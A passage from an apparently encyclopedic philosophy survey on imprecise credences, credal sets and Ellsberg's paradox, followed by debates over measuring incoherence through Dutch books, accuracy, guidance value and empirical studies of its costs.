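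Imprecise credences also allow an agent to decline both sides of a bet. An agent with credence 0.44 in toothpaste finds at least one side of every bet on it acceptable, since it will buy a $1 ticket for 44 cents or less and sell one for 44 cents or more. If its credence runs from 0.1 to 0.8 and it sets separate buying and selling prices, it will pay at most 10 cents and sell for at least 80 cents, and it can decline to buy or sell at any price in between.

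Carr's complaint that the ends of a range are as arbitrary as a single number has force in the toothpaste case, but sometimes the evidence fixes the ends. Suppose an agent has credence 0.7 in rain in one city and 0.6 in rain in another, and knows nothing about how the two are related. The axioms then require the probability of rain in both to be between 0.3 and 0.6. If the agent chose 0.42, she would be treating the two as independent, and if she chose any other single number, she would be assuming some other relationship without evidence for it.

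### Weight, balance and specificity

The weight of an agent's evidence is how much of it there is, and its balance is how far it favours one side. The economist John Maynard Keynes observed in 1921 that new evidence can make a hypothesis more or less probable but always adds weight. Joyce adds specificity, which is how narrowly the evidence limits the reasonable credences.

Lyon describes an urn of 100 balls, of which 30 are black and 70 are red or blue in unknown proportions. An agent's credence in drawing a blue ball is the range from 0 to 0.7. A trustworthy friend says that between 30 and 60 of the balls are blue, which narrows the range to 0.3 to 0.6. An even more trustworthy friend convinces the agent that the first was lying, and the range widens again to roughly 0 to 0.7. The weight of the agent's evidence has increased twice, but its specificity, which Lyon measures as 1 minus the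 width of the range, has gone from 0.3 to 0.7 and back to about 0.3.

The width of a range is therefore a poor measure of how much evidence an agent has. Two equally reliable witnesses who disagree about which way a coin is biased may leave a wide range even though they provide plenty of evidence. Conversely, in the case of the 1984 births, the agent has very little evidence but should have a credence close to 0.5.

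The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* describes three tennis matches devised by Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin. In the first, the agent knows that the players are evenly matched. In the second, it has never heard of either player. In the third, it knows that one player is much better but not which one. The evidence is balanced in all three, and a precise agent would probably have credence 0.5 in each case that the player serving first will win. Gärdenfors and Sahlin represent the agent's opinion by a set of distributions, each with a degree of reliability. The most reliable distributions cluster around 0.5 in the first match, spread widely in the second and lie towards the two extremes in the third.

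A precise Bayesian can also distinguish these cases by how the agent's credence would change after it watched a few games. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that this difference in resilience cannot justify preferring a bet on a coin known to be fair to the same bet on a coin of unknown bias. If both credences are 0.5, the two bets have the same expected utility.

### Unranked options

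Kaplan rejects Savage's completeness axiom because an agent can be undecided between two options without being indifferent. An undecided agent has not concluded, as an indifferent one has, that the options are equally good. One objection is that this difference never appears in behaviour, because the agent has to choose something and the choice can count as its preference.

Slightly improving a bet shows how an imprecise credence differs from a credence of 0.5. Suppose one bet pays $100 if the stranger's next item is toothpaste, and another pays $100 if a fair coin lands heads. An agent with credence 0.5 in toothpaste values both bets at $50 and is indifferent. Raising the toothpaste prize to $101 makes that bet worth $50.50, so the agent now prefers it. For an agent whose credence runs from 0.1 to 0.8, the same change raises the bet's value from between $10 and $80 to between $10.10 and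 $80.80. The toothpaste bet is still better than the coin bet under some probabilities in that range and worse under others. Its prize would have to exceed $500 to make it better under all of them, or fall below $62.50 to make it worse under all of them.

This test shows that indifference and indecision are different attitudes, but not that indecision is rational. Someone who ignores differences of a dollar would behave the same way. Defenders of imprecision add that it seems reasonable to leave some options unranked when the evidence is so poor. On Kaplan's account, the agent's credal set then contains a distribution for each way of filling the gaps in the agent's preferences while satisfying the other axioms.

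### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described choices that seem reasonable to many people but that no precise credences can justify. An urn contains 90 marbles. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone draws a marble at random, and the agent can bet on its colour. With a prize of $90, the four bets are:

| Bet | Red | Blue | Yellow | Expected value |
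|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | $90 | $0 | $0 | $30 |
| II | $0 | $90 | $0 | $0 to $60 |
| III | $90 | $0 | $90 | $30 to $90 |
| IV | $0 | $90 | $90 | $60 |

Many people prefer I to II and IV to III, choosing in each pair the bet whose chance of winning they know. Let r, b and y be an agent's credences in red, blue and yellow. If the agent maximizes expected utility, preferring I to II requires r to be greater than b. Preferring IV to III requires b + y to be greater than r + y, so b must be greater than r. No distribution satisfies both conditions. Ordinary dislike of financial risk cannot explain the pattern, because every bet pays either $90 or nothing, so the agent should prefer whichever is more likely to win. The pattern also violates Savage's axiom that an outcome shared by two options must not affect which one the agent prefers. Bets I and II both pay nothing on yellow, bets III and IV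 both pay $90 on yellow, and the pairs are otherwise identical.

Katie Steele pointed out in 2007 that the agent can't simply have a precise credence that it fails to identify, since no precise credence would support both preferences. A credal set can instead contain a distribution for every value of b from 0 to 2/3, with r fixed at 1/3. Distributions with b below 1/3 favour I and III, and those with b above 1/3 favour II and IV, so the set ranks neither pair. The agent can then choose by some further standard. If it compares the lowest expected values, it prefers I to II ($30 against $0) and IV to III ($60 against $30). A more optimistic agent with the same set might compare the highest values and prefer II and III. The credal set therefore makes the common pattern possible, but an aversion to unknown chances explains it.

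The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the pattern as far from universal but robust across many experiments, citing a 1992 review by Camerer and Weber and a 1995 paper by Fox and Tversky. It also cites experiments by Binmore and colleagues in 2012 and Voorhoeve and colleagues in 2016 that suggest the pattern is rarer than people usually assume. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein offer an explanation that doesn't require imprecise credences. In everyday life, someone who offers a bet often has an advantage, so people may use rules of thumb suited to odds that the other party can manipulate. The frequency of the pattern can't establish whether the preferences are rational, but if most people lacked them, defenders of imprecision could rely less on their intuitive appeal.

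### Why a range is not enough

Separate ranges for blue and yellow omit the fact that the two credences always sum to 2/3, just as separate ranges for heads and tails omit the fact that those credences sum to 1. Ranges can also omit comparisons. Suppose an agent's credence in snow in London on New Year's Day runs from 0.1 to 0.4, and its credence in deep snow there runs from 0.05 to 0.3. The ranges overlap, but the agent may still be sure that deep snow is less likely than snow, because every distribution in the set gives deep snow a lower probability.

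Judgments of independence also depend on the whole set. Two advisers might both consider events X and Y independent but disagree about how likely they are. If one gives each event a probability of 1/3, the probability of both is 1/9. If the other gives each 2/3, the probability of both is 4/9. Averaging their opinions gives each event a probability of 1/2 and both together a probability of 5/18. Independence would require 1/4, so the average doesn't treat the events as independent. A set containing only the advisers' two distributions preserves their agreement about independence.

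This example creates a difficulty for Levi, who thought a credal set records a conflict between opinions. He argued that the set should include every weighted average of its members, because each is a possible way to resolve the conflict. His set for the two advisers would therefore contain distributions on which X and Y are dependent, although neither adviser thinks they are.

### Permitted or required

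Some defenders hold only that imprecise credences are sometimes permissible. Others, including Joyce and Kaplan, hold that the evidence can make precise credences irrational. The argument from unranked options most directly supports the weaker claim, while the toothpaste argument, if it succeeds, supports the stronger one. Carr's thesis that precise credences are always permissible contradicts only the stronger claim. Elga argues against the weaker claim, so his argument would refute both.

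Kaplan accepts that an unattainable standard can still be worth aiming for, but he argues that complete preferences are the wrong standard because an agent who has them is "not giving evidence its due". The philosopher Richard Jeffrey was more permissive. He agreed that a rational agent need not have precise credences, but he was willing to spread his own evenly over the possibilities, and he expected Kaplan to regard this as unjustified precision.

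Anyone who thinks rationality requires imprecise credences must also explain how imprecise they have to be. Roger White formulated, without endorsing, the chance grounding thesis, on which an agent's credences must cover every objective chance that the evidence leaves open. If a coin's chance of heads could be anything from 0.2 to 0.8, the agent's credence must fill that range. Mahtani reports that Joyce preferred a weaker requirement, which applies only when the agent has no relevant evidence beyond the limits on the chance. Suppose the agent also knows that the coin came at random from a bag in which every coin with chance v of heads is paired with one whose chance of heads is 1 − v. A precise credence of 0.5 is then permissible. Those who think rationality permits imprecision but doesn't require it can say that the agent's credence must stay between 0.2 and 0.8 but need not fill the range.

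### What a credal set represents

Lyon doubts that anyone's state of belief literally is a credal set. If the urn contained "about 30" black balls instead of exactly 30, the matching principle would rule out a range with exact limits as well as an exact number. Lyon therefore treats credal sets as imperfect models of credences that are, and often should be, vague. Christensen makes a similar point with Lake Champlain, which has no exact northern or southern edge. A range of latitudes still describes its location better than a single latitude does.

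In *The Dispositional Account of Credence*, Mahtani connects imprecision to how an agent would bet. Suppose someone has to name a betting rate for the proposition that their neighbour has a tin of sardines. They might say 0.356, but with the same evidence and no lapse in rationality, they could just as easily have said 0.357 on a whim. Mahtani defines their credal state by all the numbers they might have named. A noise model would attribute this variation to misreadings of memory, but on Mahtani's account it is part of having an imprecise credence. Unlike accounts based on buying and selling prices, Mahtani's does not require a gap between those prices.

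Roberts, in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, interprets the credal set as representing vagueness about a single credence. Someone of borderline height is either tall or not tall, but there may be no fact about which. Roberts suggests that an agent similarly has one exact credence in each proposition, but it may be indeterminate which number it is. This differs from having a credence that the agent can't identify, because when the credence is indeterminate there is no definite number to discover. The members of the credal set are the admissible ways of making the phrase "the agent's credences" exact, and a claim about those credences is definitely true only if it is true on all of them.

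Roberts can then keep the orthodox rule that an agent should maximize expected utility by its own credences, although it may be indeterminate which option does so. But the defence of Ellsberg's preferences fails on this reading. Under every admissible distribution, it is a mistake to prefer I to II, to prefer IV to III, or both. An agent with both preferences has therefore definitely made a mistake, even if there is no fact about which preference is mistaken.

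## The view that limited agents should approach coherence

Orthodox Bayesians and most defenders of credal sets treat coherence as a condition of rationality, but people often fail to meet it. *Updating Incoherent Credences* (De Bona and Staffel 2021) cites psychological studies in which people's credences violate the probability axioms, sometimes slightly and sometimes severely.

Staffel (2018), in *Unsettled Thoughts*, accepts that human thinkers can't reach the ideal and asks why it is better to be closer to it. Some goods bring no benefit to people who narrowly miss them. In Jackson's examples, the second-best candidate for a dream job gets nothing, but someone who has partly learned a language already enjoys some of the benefits. Staffel argues that coherence is more like the language, because thinkers gain some of its benefits by getting closer to it.

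She identifies a benefit that coherent credences provide and incoherent ones lack, and then looks for a measure of distance from coherence on which getting closer brings more of that benefit. She applies this strategy to two functions of credences: guiding action, where the benefit of coherence is protection from sure loss, and representing the world, where the benefit is accuracy.

### Sure loss per unit staked

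The sure loss from a Dutch book depends on the size of the bets. An agent with credence 0.5 in H and 0.3 in not-H loses $0.20 by selling a $1 ticket on each, and $20 by selling a hundred of each. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2002), in *Measures of incoherence*, therefore divide the sure loss by the size of the bets. The agent's rate of incoherence is the highest such ratio for any set of bets.

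The size of a single bet can be measured by its stake, by the most the agent could lose on it, or by the most the other side could lose. The size of several bets together can be the sum of their sizes or the largest of them, which gives six measures. If size means stake, the agent's $0.20 loss on two $1 tickets is 0.1 of the total stake and 0.2 of the largest stake.

Dividing the sure loss by the most the agent could lose has the odd result that every credence below 1 in a tautology gets the same score. An agent with credence 0.9 would sell a $1 ticket on the tautology for $0.90 and be sure to lose $0.10. That is also the most it could lose, so the ratio is 1. An agent with credence 0.2 would be sure to lose $0.80, and its ratio would also be 1. One reason De Bona and Staffel prefer dividing by the stake is that it gives 0.1 and 0.8 instead.

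### Distance to the nearest coherent credences

The other approach measures incoherence without using bets, by how far the agent would have to change its credences to become coherent. This distance depends on how one combines the changes to different credences. The table gives three common distances for credences of 0.5 in H and 0.3 in not-H.

| Distance | Formula | Result | Nearest coherent credences |
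|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan | sum of the changes | 0.2 | any coherent pair from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7 and 0.3 |
| Euclidean | square root of the sum of squared changes | about 0.14 | 0.6 and 0.4 |
| Chebyshev | largest single change | 0.1 | 0.6 and 0.4 |

The Manhattan and Chebyshev distances equal the two rates of sure loss, 0.2 and 0.1 respectively. This equality holds for any finite list of propositions.

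### Why the two kinds of measure agree

Suppose a bettor is looking for the largest profit that an agent's prices guarantee. Let pᵢ be the agent's credence in proposition i. Let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if that proposition is true in case j, and 0 if it is false. The bettor's stake on the proposition is bᵢ, which is positive for tickets bought from the agent and negative for tickets sold to it. With total stakes capped at 1, the bettor's problem is:

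maximize over b: minⱼ Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ), subject to Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1

Andrews (2026) notes in *Revealed Rationality* that this is a linear program, a type of optimization problem that computers can solve efficiently. Its optimal value is 0 exactly when the credences are coherent. For credences of 0.5 and 0.3, the bettor does best by buying half a ticket on each proposition. The profit is 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.1 if H is true and 0.5 × 0.7 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.1 if H is false.

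Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, use the same program to test language models. They prove that the largest guaranteed profit equals the Chebyshev distance between the agent's credences and the nearest coherent ones. If the profit is 0.1, the agent can become coherent without changing any credence by more than 0.1, but it must change at least one by that much.

The profit can't exceed this distance. If the agent's credences were 0.6 and 0.4, its prices would be $0.60 and $0.40, and no set of bets would guarantee the bettor a profit. The agent's actual prices differ from these by only $0.10 per $1 ticket, so bets with total stakes of $1 can't guarantee more than $0.10.

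The proof uses the minimax theorem from game theory to show that some set of bets reaches this limit. It considers a game in which the bettor chooses the stakes, and an opponent then chooses a probability distribution over the possible cases to minimize the bettor's expected profit. The opponent can do no better than to put all the probability on the bettor's worst case, so the expected profit equals the guaranteed profit. By the minimax theorem, the result is the same if the opponent chooses first.

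In that version, the bettor knows the distribution and puts the whole stake on the proposition for which the agent's credence differs most from the distribution's probability. The bettor's expected profit equals that gap, so the opponent chooses the distribution that minimizes the largest gap. If the distribution gives H a probability of x, the gaps are |x − 0.5| and |0.7 − x|. The larger gap is smallest when x is 0.6, where both are 0.1.

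If the cap of 1 applies to each bet separately, a bettor who knows the distribution places a full stake on every proposition and expects to gain the sum of the gaps. The largest guaranteed profit is then the smallest total adjustment, or Manhattan distance, which is 0.2 for this agent.

De Bona and Staffel prefer to cap each bet because a measure that caps total stakes reflects only the worst incoherence. Suppose the agent also has credences of 0.5 and 0.3 in a second proposition, unrelated to H, and its negation. The measure stays at 0.1 if total stakes are capped, because the bettor gains nothing by spreading the same stake over four tickets, but it doubles to 0.4 if each bet is capped. A drawback of capping each bet is that an agent with more opinions will tend to look more incoherent simply because it has more opportunities for error.

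### A path that improves accuracy and reduces sure loss

If an agent moves every credence the same fraction of the way towards any coherent set, its rate of sure loss falls by at least that fraction. The effect on accuracy depends on which coherent set it moves towards. An agent with credences of 0.5 in H and 0.3 in its negation could become coherent by raising its credence in H to 0.7, but if H is false, its Brier score would worsen from 0.74 to 0.98. Moving towards 0.6 and 0.4 instead would improve its score whether or not H is true.

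| Credences in H and not-H | Brier score if H is true | Brier score if H is false | Sure loss per unit of total stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.3 | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.1 |
| 0.55 and 0.35 | 0.325 | 0.725 | 0.05 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.72 | 0 |

Staffel's main result is that every incoherent agent has a path like this, which makes it more accurate in every possible case and reduces its sure loss. An agent that gets only halfway along the path still benefits in both ways.

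The argument assumes that the measure of inaccuracy is convex, meaning that a weighted average of two sets of credences is never more inaccurate than the same weighted average of their inaccuracies. If an agent's credences are incoherent, the nearest coherent credences dominate them, when distance is measured in the way that corresponds to the inaccuracy measure. Convexity implies that any credences on the straight line between the two sets also dominate the agent's own. The Brier score is convex, but some other strictly proper measures are not.

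This result compares an agent's credences only with others on one particular path, so it does not imply that the less incoherent of two agents is always more accurate. For example, someone with credences of 0.7 in H and 0.3 in not-H is coherent but, if H is false, less accurate than someone with credences of 0.5 and 0.3.

A less incoherent agent misses a smaller guaranteed improvement. On the Brier score, the largest guaranteed improvement is the squared Euclidean distance to the nearest coherent credences, which is 0.02 for credences of 0.5 and 0.3. Concluding that the less incoherent agent is more rational requires the further premise that it is better to miss a smaller guaranteed improvement. Babic objects that comparisons between incoherent agents are too sensitive to luck, since the evidence an agent happens to receive can determine whether updating makes it more incoherent.

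### Joshua's coin

In *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value*, Konek applies Easwaran and Fitelson's worry about accuracy and evidence to Staffel's argument, using a case that they and Joyce discuss. Joshua has credence 0.2 that a coin will land heads and 0.2 that it will land tails. He knows that the chance of heads is 0.2 and has no other relevant evidence. The nearest coherent credences by Euclidean distance are 0.5 and 0.5, but his evidence supports 0.2 and 0.8.

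| Joshua's credences in heads and tails | Brier score if heads | Brier score if tails | Expected score, given the chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.2 (now) | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 0.35 and 0.35 (halfway to the nearest) | 0.545 | 0.545 | 0.545 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 (the nearest) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 and 0.5 (halfway to the chances) | 0.89 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| 0.2 and 0.8 (the chances) | 1.28 | 0.08 | 0.32 |

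Moving towards 0.5 and 0.5 is sure to make Joshua more accurate. Moving towards the chances makes him less accurate if the coin lands heads, but he knows that tails is four times as likely, and his expected score is better than if he moves towards 0.5 and 0.5. Konek points out that this is true on every strictly proper measure.

Joyce replies that calling credences of 0.5 and 0.5 more accurate does not recommend them, just as saying that the weather is better in Churchill, in northern Manitoba, than in Vostok does not recommend Manitoba's climate.

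Staffel can accept much of this. She suggests moving straight to the nearest coherent credences only when the agent has no information that one credence needs more revision than another, and Joshua has such information. De Bona and Staffel likewise say that an agent who discovers the specific error behind its incoherence should correct that error. According to Jackson, Staffel also considers agents subject to several norms and leans towards measuring their distance from credences that satisfy all the norms together. If one of those norms is to match known chances, Joshua's credences must be 0.2 and 0.8. By Manhattan distance, these are as close to his current credences as 0.5 and 0.5 are, since both require a total change of 0.6.

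The practical version of the case is harder to answer because it challenges the use of sure loss to measure how well credences guide action. Joshua has to choose between options F and G.

| Option | Heads | Tails | Expected payoff, given the chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 3 | 4 | 3.8 |
| G | −1 | 6 | 4.6 |

G is better when the probability of heads is below 1/3, and F is better when it is above. Konek considers what Joshua would choose if he relied on each of his credences separately. Using his credence of 0.2 in heads, he would give tails a probability of 0.8 and choose G. Using his credence of 0.2 in tails, he would give heads a probability of 0.8 and choose F. The expected payoffs of these two choices sum to 8.4.

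At 0.5 and 0.5, Joshua would choose F whichever credence he used, and the sum would fall to 7.6. At 0.2 and 0.8, he would choose G both times, and the sum would rise to 9.2. His sure loss per unit of total stake falls from 0.3 to 0 at the same rate on both paths, so it doesn't show that the first worsens his choices and the second improves them.

Konek shows more generally that whenever Joshua has two options whose payoffs depend on the coin, moving towards the chances never makes his choices worse in expectation, while moving towards 0.5 and 0.5 sometimes does. Even credences of 0.2 and 0.794, which allow a small sure loss, guide these choices at least as well as the coherent credences 0.5 and 0.5. Conspiracy theorists can be as coherent as expert forecasters, but the forecasters' credences are better guides to action.

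The drop from 8.4 to 7.6 depends on treating the two credences separately. If Joshua used both as weights in a single calculation, F would be worth 0.2 × 3 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.4 and G would be worth 0.2 × (−1) + 0.2 × 6 = 1. He would choose F from the start, and moving to 0.5 and 0.5 would make no difference. But moving to 0.2 and 0.8 would lead him to choose G, the better option, so on this method, too, the rate of sure loss doesn't measure something that matters to his choices.

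### Measuring how well credences guide action

Konek keeps Staffel's strategy but replaces sure loss with guidance value, a measure of how close an agent's choices come to the best available. A simple case is an offer to sell the agent a $1 ticket on X at price q. An agent with credence x in X buys if x is above q. If X is true, an agent that declined has missed a gain of 1 − q. If X is false, an agent that bought has lost q. The agent may face many different prices, so Konek averages these shortfalls, giving each price a weight m(q):

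average shortfall if X is true = ∫ₓ¹ (1 − q) m(q) dq

average shortfall if X is false = ∫₀ˣ q m(q) dq

When all prices from 0 to 1 have equal weight, the shortfalls are (1 − x)²/2 and x²/2, half the credence's contribution to the Brier score. Levinstein uses a theorem of Schervish's to explain that, under some natural assumptions, this kind of averaging produces the measures of inaccuracy that philosophers already accept. For every incoherent set of credences, some coherent set is therefore sure to guide action better. For Joshua, moving towards the chances has the higher expected guidance value however the prices are weighted.

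The weights could represent how likely the agent is to face each decision or how much the agent cares about making it well. Konek rejects the second interpretation as wishful thinking. If Joshua were sure to face only the decisions he cares about least, having credences that were good guides in the others wouldn't help him.

The amended argument has its own weakness, because an agent's measures of accuracy and guidance value may weight prices differently. For example, an agent with credence 0.9 in X and 0.2 in not-X must reduce both credences to be sure of improving its score by a small change. On the Brier score, it must reduce the second by between 0.5 and 1.125 times as much as the first. The logarithmic score, which gives more weight to prices near 0 and 1, requires a ratio between about 0.89 and 2. The spherical score, which is strictly proper but not convex, requires one between about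 0.38 and 0.85. If the agent uses the spherical score for accuracy and the logarithmic score for guidance value, no small change is sure to improve both.

Konek excludes such combinations by assuming that the two measures are similar enough, but he does not claim to have defended this assumption properly. It is unclear why the decisions an agent is likely to face should have much to do with the right way to measure its accuracy. He thinks the assumption is neither clearly easier nor clearly harder to defend than Staffel's requirement of convexity. His proof also covers only credences in one proposition and its negation, and his measure considers only choices between two options. Without the similarity assumption, such an agent can still move towards coherence in a way that is sure to make its credences more accurate, or in a way that is sure to make them guide its actions better, but it may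 not be able to do both at once.

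## The view that coherence is not a requirement of rationality

Staffel and Konek disagree about how to measure the benefits of approaching coherence, but both treat coherence as an ideal. Some philosophers and psychologists deny that rationality requires it. They can still criticize credences of 0.75 in rain and 0.30 in no rain for fitting the evidence badly, being inaccurate or leading to bad results, but they don't count their incoherence as a further fault.

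### Reasons before coherence

As Daoust (2020) reports, John Broome is convinced that coherence requirements have authority over us but has not found a satisfactory argument for this. Niko Kolodny has argued that there is no reason to be consistent, and that what matters about beliefs is whether they are true.

Kolodny still has to explain why incoherence seems irrational. Worsnip, in *Evidence-Coherence Conflicts Revisited*, examines one explanation, the Guarantee Hypothesis, on which anyone with incoherent attitudes has at least one attitude that their reasons don't support. For example, no evidence could adequately support both the belief that it is raining and the belief that it isn't. Similarly, if the evidence supports credences of exactly 0.7 in rain and 0.3 in no rain, someone with credences of 0.75 and 0.3 has a credence in rain that the evidence doesn't support. If the hypothesis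 is true, a separate coherence requirement would rule out only combinations of attitudes that already include an unsupported one.

The hypothesis fails if an agent can respond correctly to its evidence and still have attitudes that conflict. Suppose an author's book makes 300 independent claims, each with a probability of 0.99 on her evidence. The probability that they are all true is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.05. Her evidence seems to support believing each claim and believing that the book contains an error, but these beliefs cannot all be true.

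Worsnip argues that this case is a problem for Kolodny's side whatever the evidence supports. If the evidence requires or even permits all these beliefs, the hypothesis is false. If it forbids the belief that there is an error, despite that belief's probability of 0.95, the only plausible explanation is that the belief would make the set inconsistent. Consistency would then help determine what the evidence supports. Kolodny's allies could reply that the author's beliefs are not irrational in any sense, but Worsnip thinks this reply assumes that evidence is the only standard.

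However, the author's credences of 0.99 in each claim and 0.05 in all of them together are coherent. The case is therefore a problem for a rule about beliefs that one either has or lacks, not for probabilism. Evidence that permits more than one response is a more relevant test for credences. Suppose the evidence permits any credence from 0.6 to 0.8 in rain and any from 0.2 to 0.4 in no rain. Credences of 0.75 and 0.30 are then permissible separately but incoherent together. Kolodny's allies could say that the evidence permits only pairs that sum to 1, because each reasonable way of weighing it yields a probability distribution. But they would then need to explain why an agent must weigh the evidence in the same way for both propositions, which looks like another coherence requirement.

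Worsnip's other case involves evidence about evidence. Miss Marple, a detective who is famously good at assessing clues, searches a mansion with her great-niece Mabel. The clues don't point to anyone, but Miss Marple mistakenly tells Mabel that they support believing the vicar did it. Mabel now has strong grounds for thinking that her evidence supports the vicar's guilt, but perhaps not enough evidence to believe that he is guilty. If so, following her evidence would leave her thinking that she ought to have a belief she doesn't have.

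One reply is that Miss Marple's testimony is also evidence against the vicar, so Mabel may have enough evidence to believe both things. Worsnip answers that it bears more directly on what the clues support than on who did it. Even if an oracle were infallible about what the evidence supports, its testimony would not make the vicar's guilt certain, since evidence can be misleading. Worsnip thinks coherence takes precedence when it conflicts with evidence in this way, but he has found no argument that the same holds for the author's book.

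The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* describes a similar puzzle about Aisha, who is highly confident of a conclusion but has reason to suspect that a lack of oxygen is impairing her judgment. It seems that she must become less confident, but her evidence still seems to strongly support the conclusion. In both cases an attitude clashes with an opinion about that attitude, so neither agent has to violate the probability axioms.

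### Sure loss as insurance

The Dutch book argument assumes that it is irrational to be open to a sure loss. Neth argues that this assumption is false for losses that build up over time. He uses "coherence" to mean avoiding such losses, and the agent in his main example, Beatrice, has credences that obey the probability axioms throughout.

He targets the philosopher David Lewis's argument that rational agents update by conditionalization. Lewis showed that if an agent plans to update in any other way, a bookmaker who knows the plan can guarantee the agent a loss by offering some bets before the agent learns something and others afterward. Beatrice plans to conditionalize but isn't certain that she will. She is about to watch two flips of a coin she believes is fair. She thinks that if the first lands heads, there is a 10% chance she will commit the gambler's fallacy and raise her credence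 in tails on the second flip to 0.9.

Before the first flip, a bookmaker sells her three bets at prices that she considers fair. The amounts here are Neth's multiplied by 100.

| Bet | Payment | Price |
|---|---|---|
| A | $100 if both flips land heads and she commits the fallacy | $2.50 |
| B | $50 unless the first flip lands heads and she commits the fallacy | $47.50 |
| C | $40 if the first flip lands heads and she commits the fallacy | $2.00 |

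She has now paid $52. If the first flip lands tails, only bet B pays, and she is down $2. The same happens if it lands heads and she conditionalizes.

If the first flip lands heads and she commits the fallacy, bet C pays $40, which leaves her down $12. Her credence in heads on the second flip is now 0.1, so she is willing to sell the bookmaker a $100 ticket on it for $10, which leaves her down $2 again. If the second flip lands tails, no more money changes hands. If it lands heads, she wins $100 on bet A and owes $100 on the ticket. She therefore loses $2 in every case, even when she reasons perfectly.

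Neth compares A and C to fire insurance. A homeowner who buys a policy loses the premium if there is no fire, and still suffers some loss if there is one. If Beatrice bought only B, she would usually gain $2.50, but if she committed the fallacy she would lose $37.50 or $137.50, depending on the second flip. Her expected loss would be $2. Buying A and C as well replaces this risk with a certain loss of $2, and if the bookmaker made them slightly cheaper, buying all three would have higher expected utility than buying B alone.

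The $2 comes from the possible sale of the ticket. The ticket is worth $50 by Beatrice's present credences, so selling it for $10 would cost her $40 on average, and she thinks there is a 5% chance that she will do this. Neth proves that a bookmaker can construct a similar set of bets against any agent who is not certain that they will conditionalize, as long as the way the agent updates provides no further evidence about the event in question. Agents who are certain that they will conditionalize cannot be exploited in this way.

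Lewis thought that being unable to tell how one would respond to evidence was itself a kind of irrationality. Neth replies that how a person will reason tomorrow is an empirical matter, and that Lewis held elsewhere that a reasonable agent starts by giving every consistent possibility some credence. Another objection is that Beatrice would do better to make no bets at all, whereas a homeowner can't eliminate the risk of fire. But refusing the first three bets would not stop her from selling the ticket later. Neth compares her to Charlie, who fears that he may be a latent pyromaniac and buys a policy that would pay out even if he burned down his own house. It would be irrational of Charlie to start the fire, but not to insure against it.

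The bookmaker must be able to observe both how the coin lands and how Beatrice updates, and Neth concedes that one might challenge this assumption. Beatrice could also refuse to watch the first flip, but she may need the information for other decisions, or someone may announce the result over a loudspeaker.

Zollman and Dorst (2024), in *Reflection, Introspection, and Book*, are less willing to excuse agents who are open to a sure loss. They count a loss as sure only if the agent could foresee it, and they conclude that an agent is irrational in many senses if she is certain now that something won't happen but is disposed to lose that certainty without good reason. They also describe a case in which removing the vulnerability would make matters worse. An agent will become certain that a fair coin landed heads if it does, but if it lands tails, her credence in heads will stay at 0.5 and she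 won't notice that this shows the coin landed tails. A bookmaker buys a $1 ticket on heads from her for $0.50 today. If her price is still $0.50 tomorrow, he sells her two such tickets at that price. She loses $0.50 whichever way the coin lands.

Her best remedy would be to notice her own credence and infer that the coin landed tails. If she can't, she could protect herself by ignoring the news whenever the coin lands heads. But suppose someone then offers her a bet that wins $1 on heads and loses $2 on tails. With her present dispositions, she will accept only if the coin has landed heads, for an expected gain of $0.50. If she ignored the news, she would always refuse and gain nothing.

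These cases count against using sure loss over time as a test of rationality, but they don't show that incoherent credences are rational. An agent who sells tickets on H and not-H for $0.50 and $0.30 at a single moment is not insuring against a future mistake. A defender of probabilism can therefore give up Dutch books over time and keep those at a single time. *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency* (2014) does roughly this. It interprets Dutch books in a way that preserves the arguments about a single time but blocks the argument for the Reflection principle, which requires an agent's present credence to match the credence it expects to have later. Beatrice violates Reflection, since her credence in tails on the second flip is 0.5 but she expects it to be 0.52 on average after the first. *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) argues that violating Reflection does not expose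 an agent to a sure loss, and only seems to because philosophers have considered too narrow a range of betting scenarios.

### What incoherence costs people

Bookmakers like Beatrice's are rare, so how much incoherence harms people is an empirical question. In *How Bad Is Incoherence?* (2016), Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig searched the psychological literature for evidence of such harm. They use "coherence" to cover consistent preferences as well as credences. None of the 107 articles they found on intransitive preferences and money pumps showed anyone repeatedly losing money by trading in a circle.

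They found 1,036 articles on preference reversals and related inconsistencies. In a typical reversal, someone prefers a 35/36 chance of winning $4 to an 11/36 chance of winning $16, but puts a higher price on the second gamble. A trader can exploit this by selling the person the second gamble for $5, swapping it for the first, and buying the first back for $3. Only four of the studies tested whether people lost money in this way. In one, the rate of reversals fell from 33% to below 5% after nine rounds of exploitation. In another, a group with no limit on the number of trades went from 55 reversals to one after three trades. A third found no drop in the frequency of reversals, which was already low, but their average cost fell by 39%.

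Arkes and colleagues also asked about 1,000 researchers on a mailing list for examples of incoherence making people poorer, less healthy or less accurate. Respondents proposed ten studies, of which only one seemed worth examining closely. Its participants bet as if a conjunction were more probable than one of its parts, but the money was hypothetical. Tversky and Kahneman had found a similar result with real payoffs in 1983. In a 2005 study by Parker and Fischhoff, people who did badly on a set of judgment problems also took more harmful risks. Arkes and colleagues set that study aside because it did not link incoherence to worse results in the same domain.

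They stress that a lack of evidence that incoherence does harm is not evidence that it does none, since researchers may have thought the harm too obvious to test, or failed to publish null results. On another interpretation of the trading experiments, people who stopped reversing their preferences after losing money had learned that the reversals were expensive. Outside the laboratory, the losses may be too small or too scattered for anyone to learn from them. Most of this research concerns preferences, so it provides little evidence about incoherent credences.

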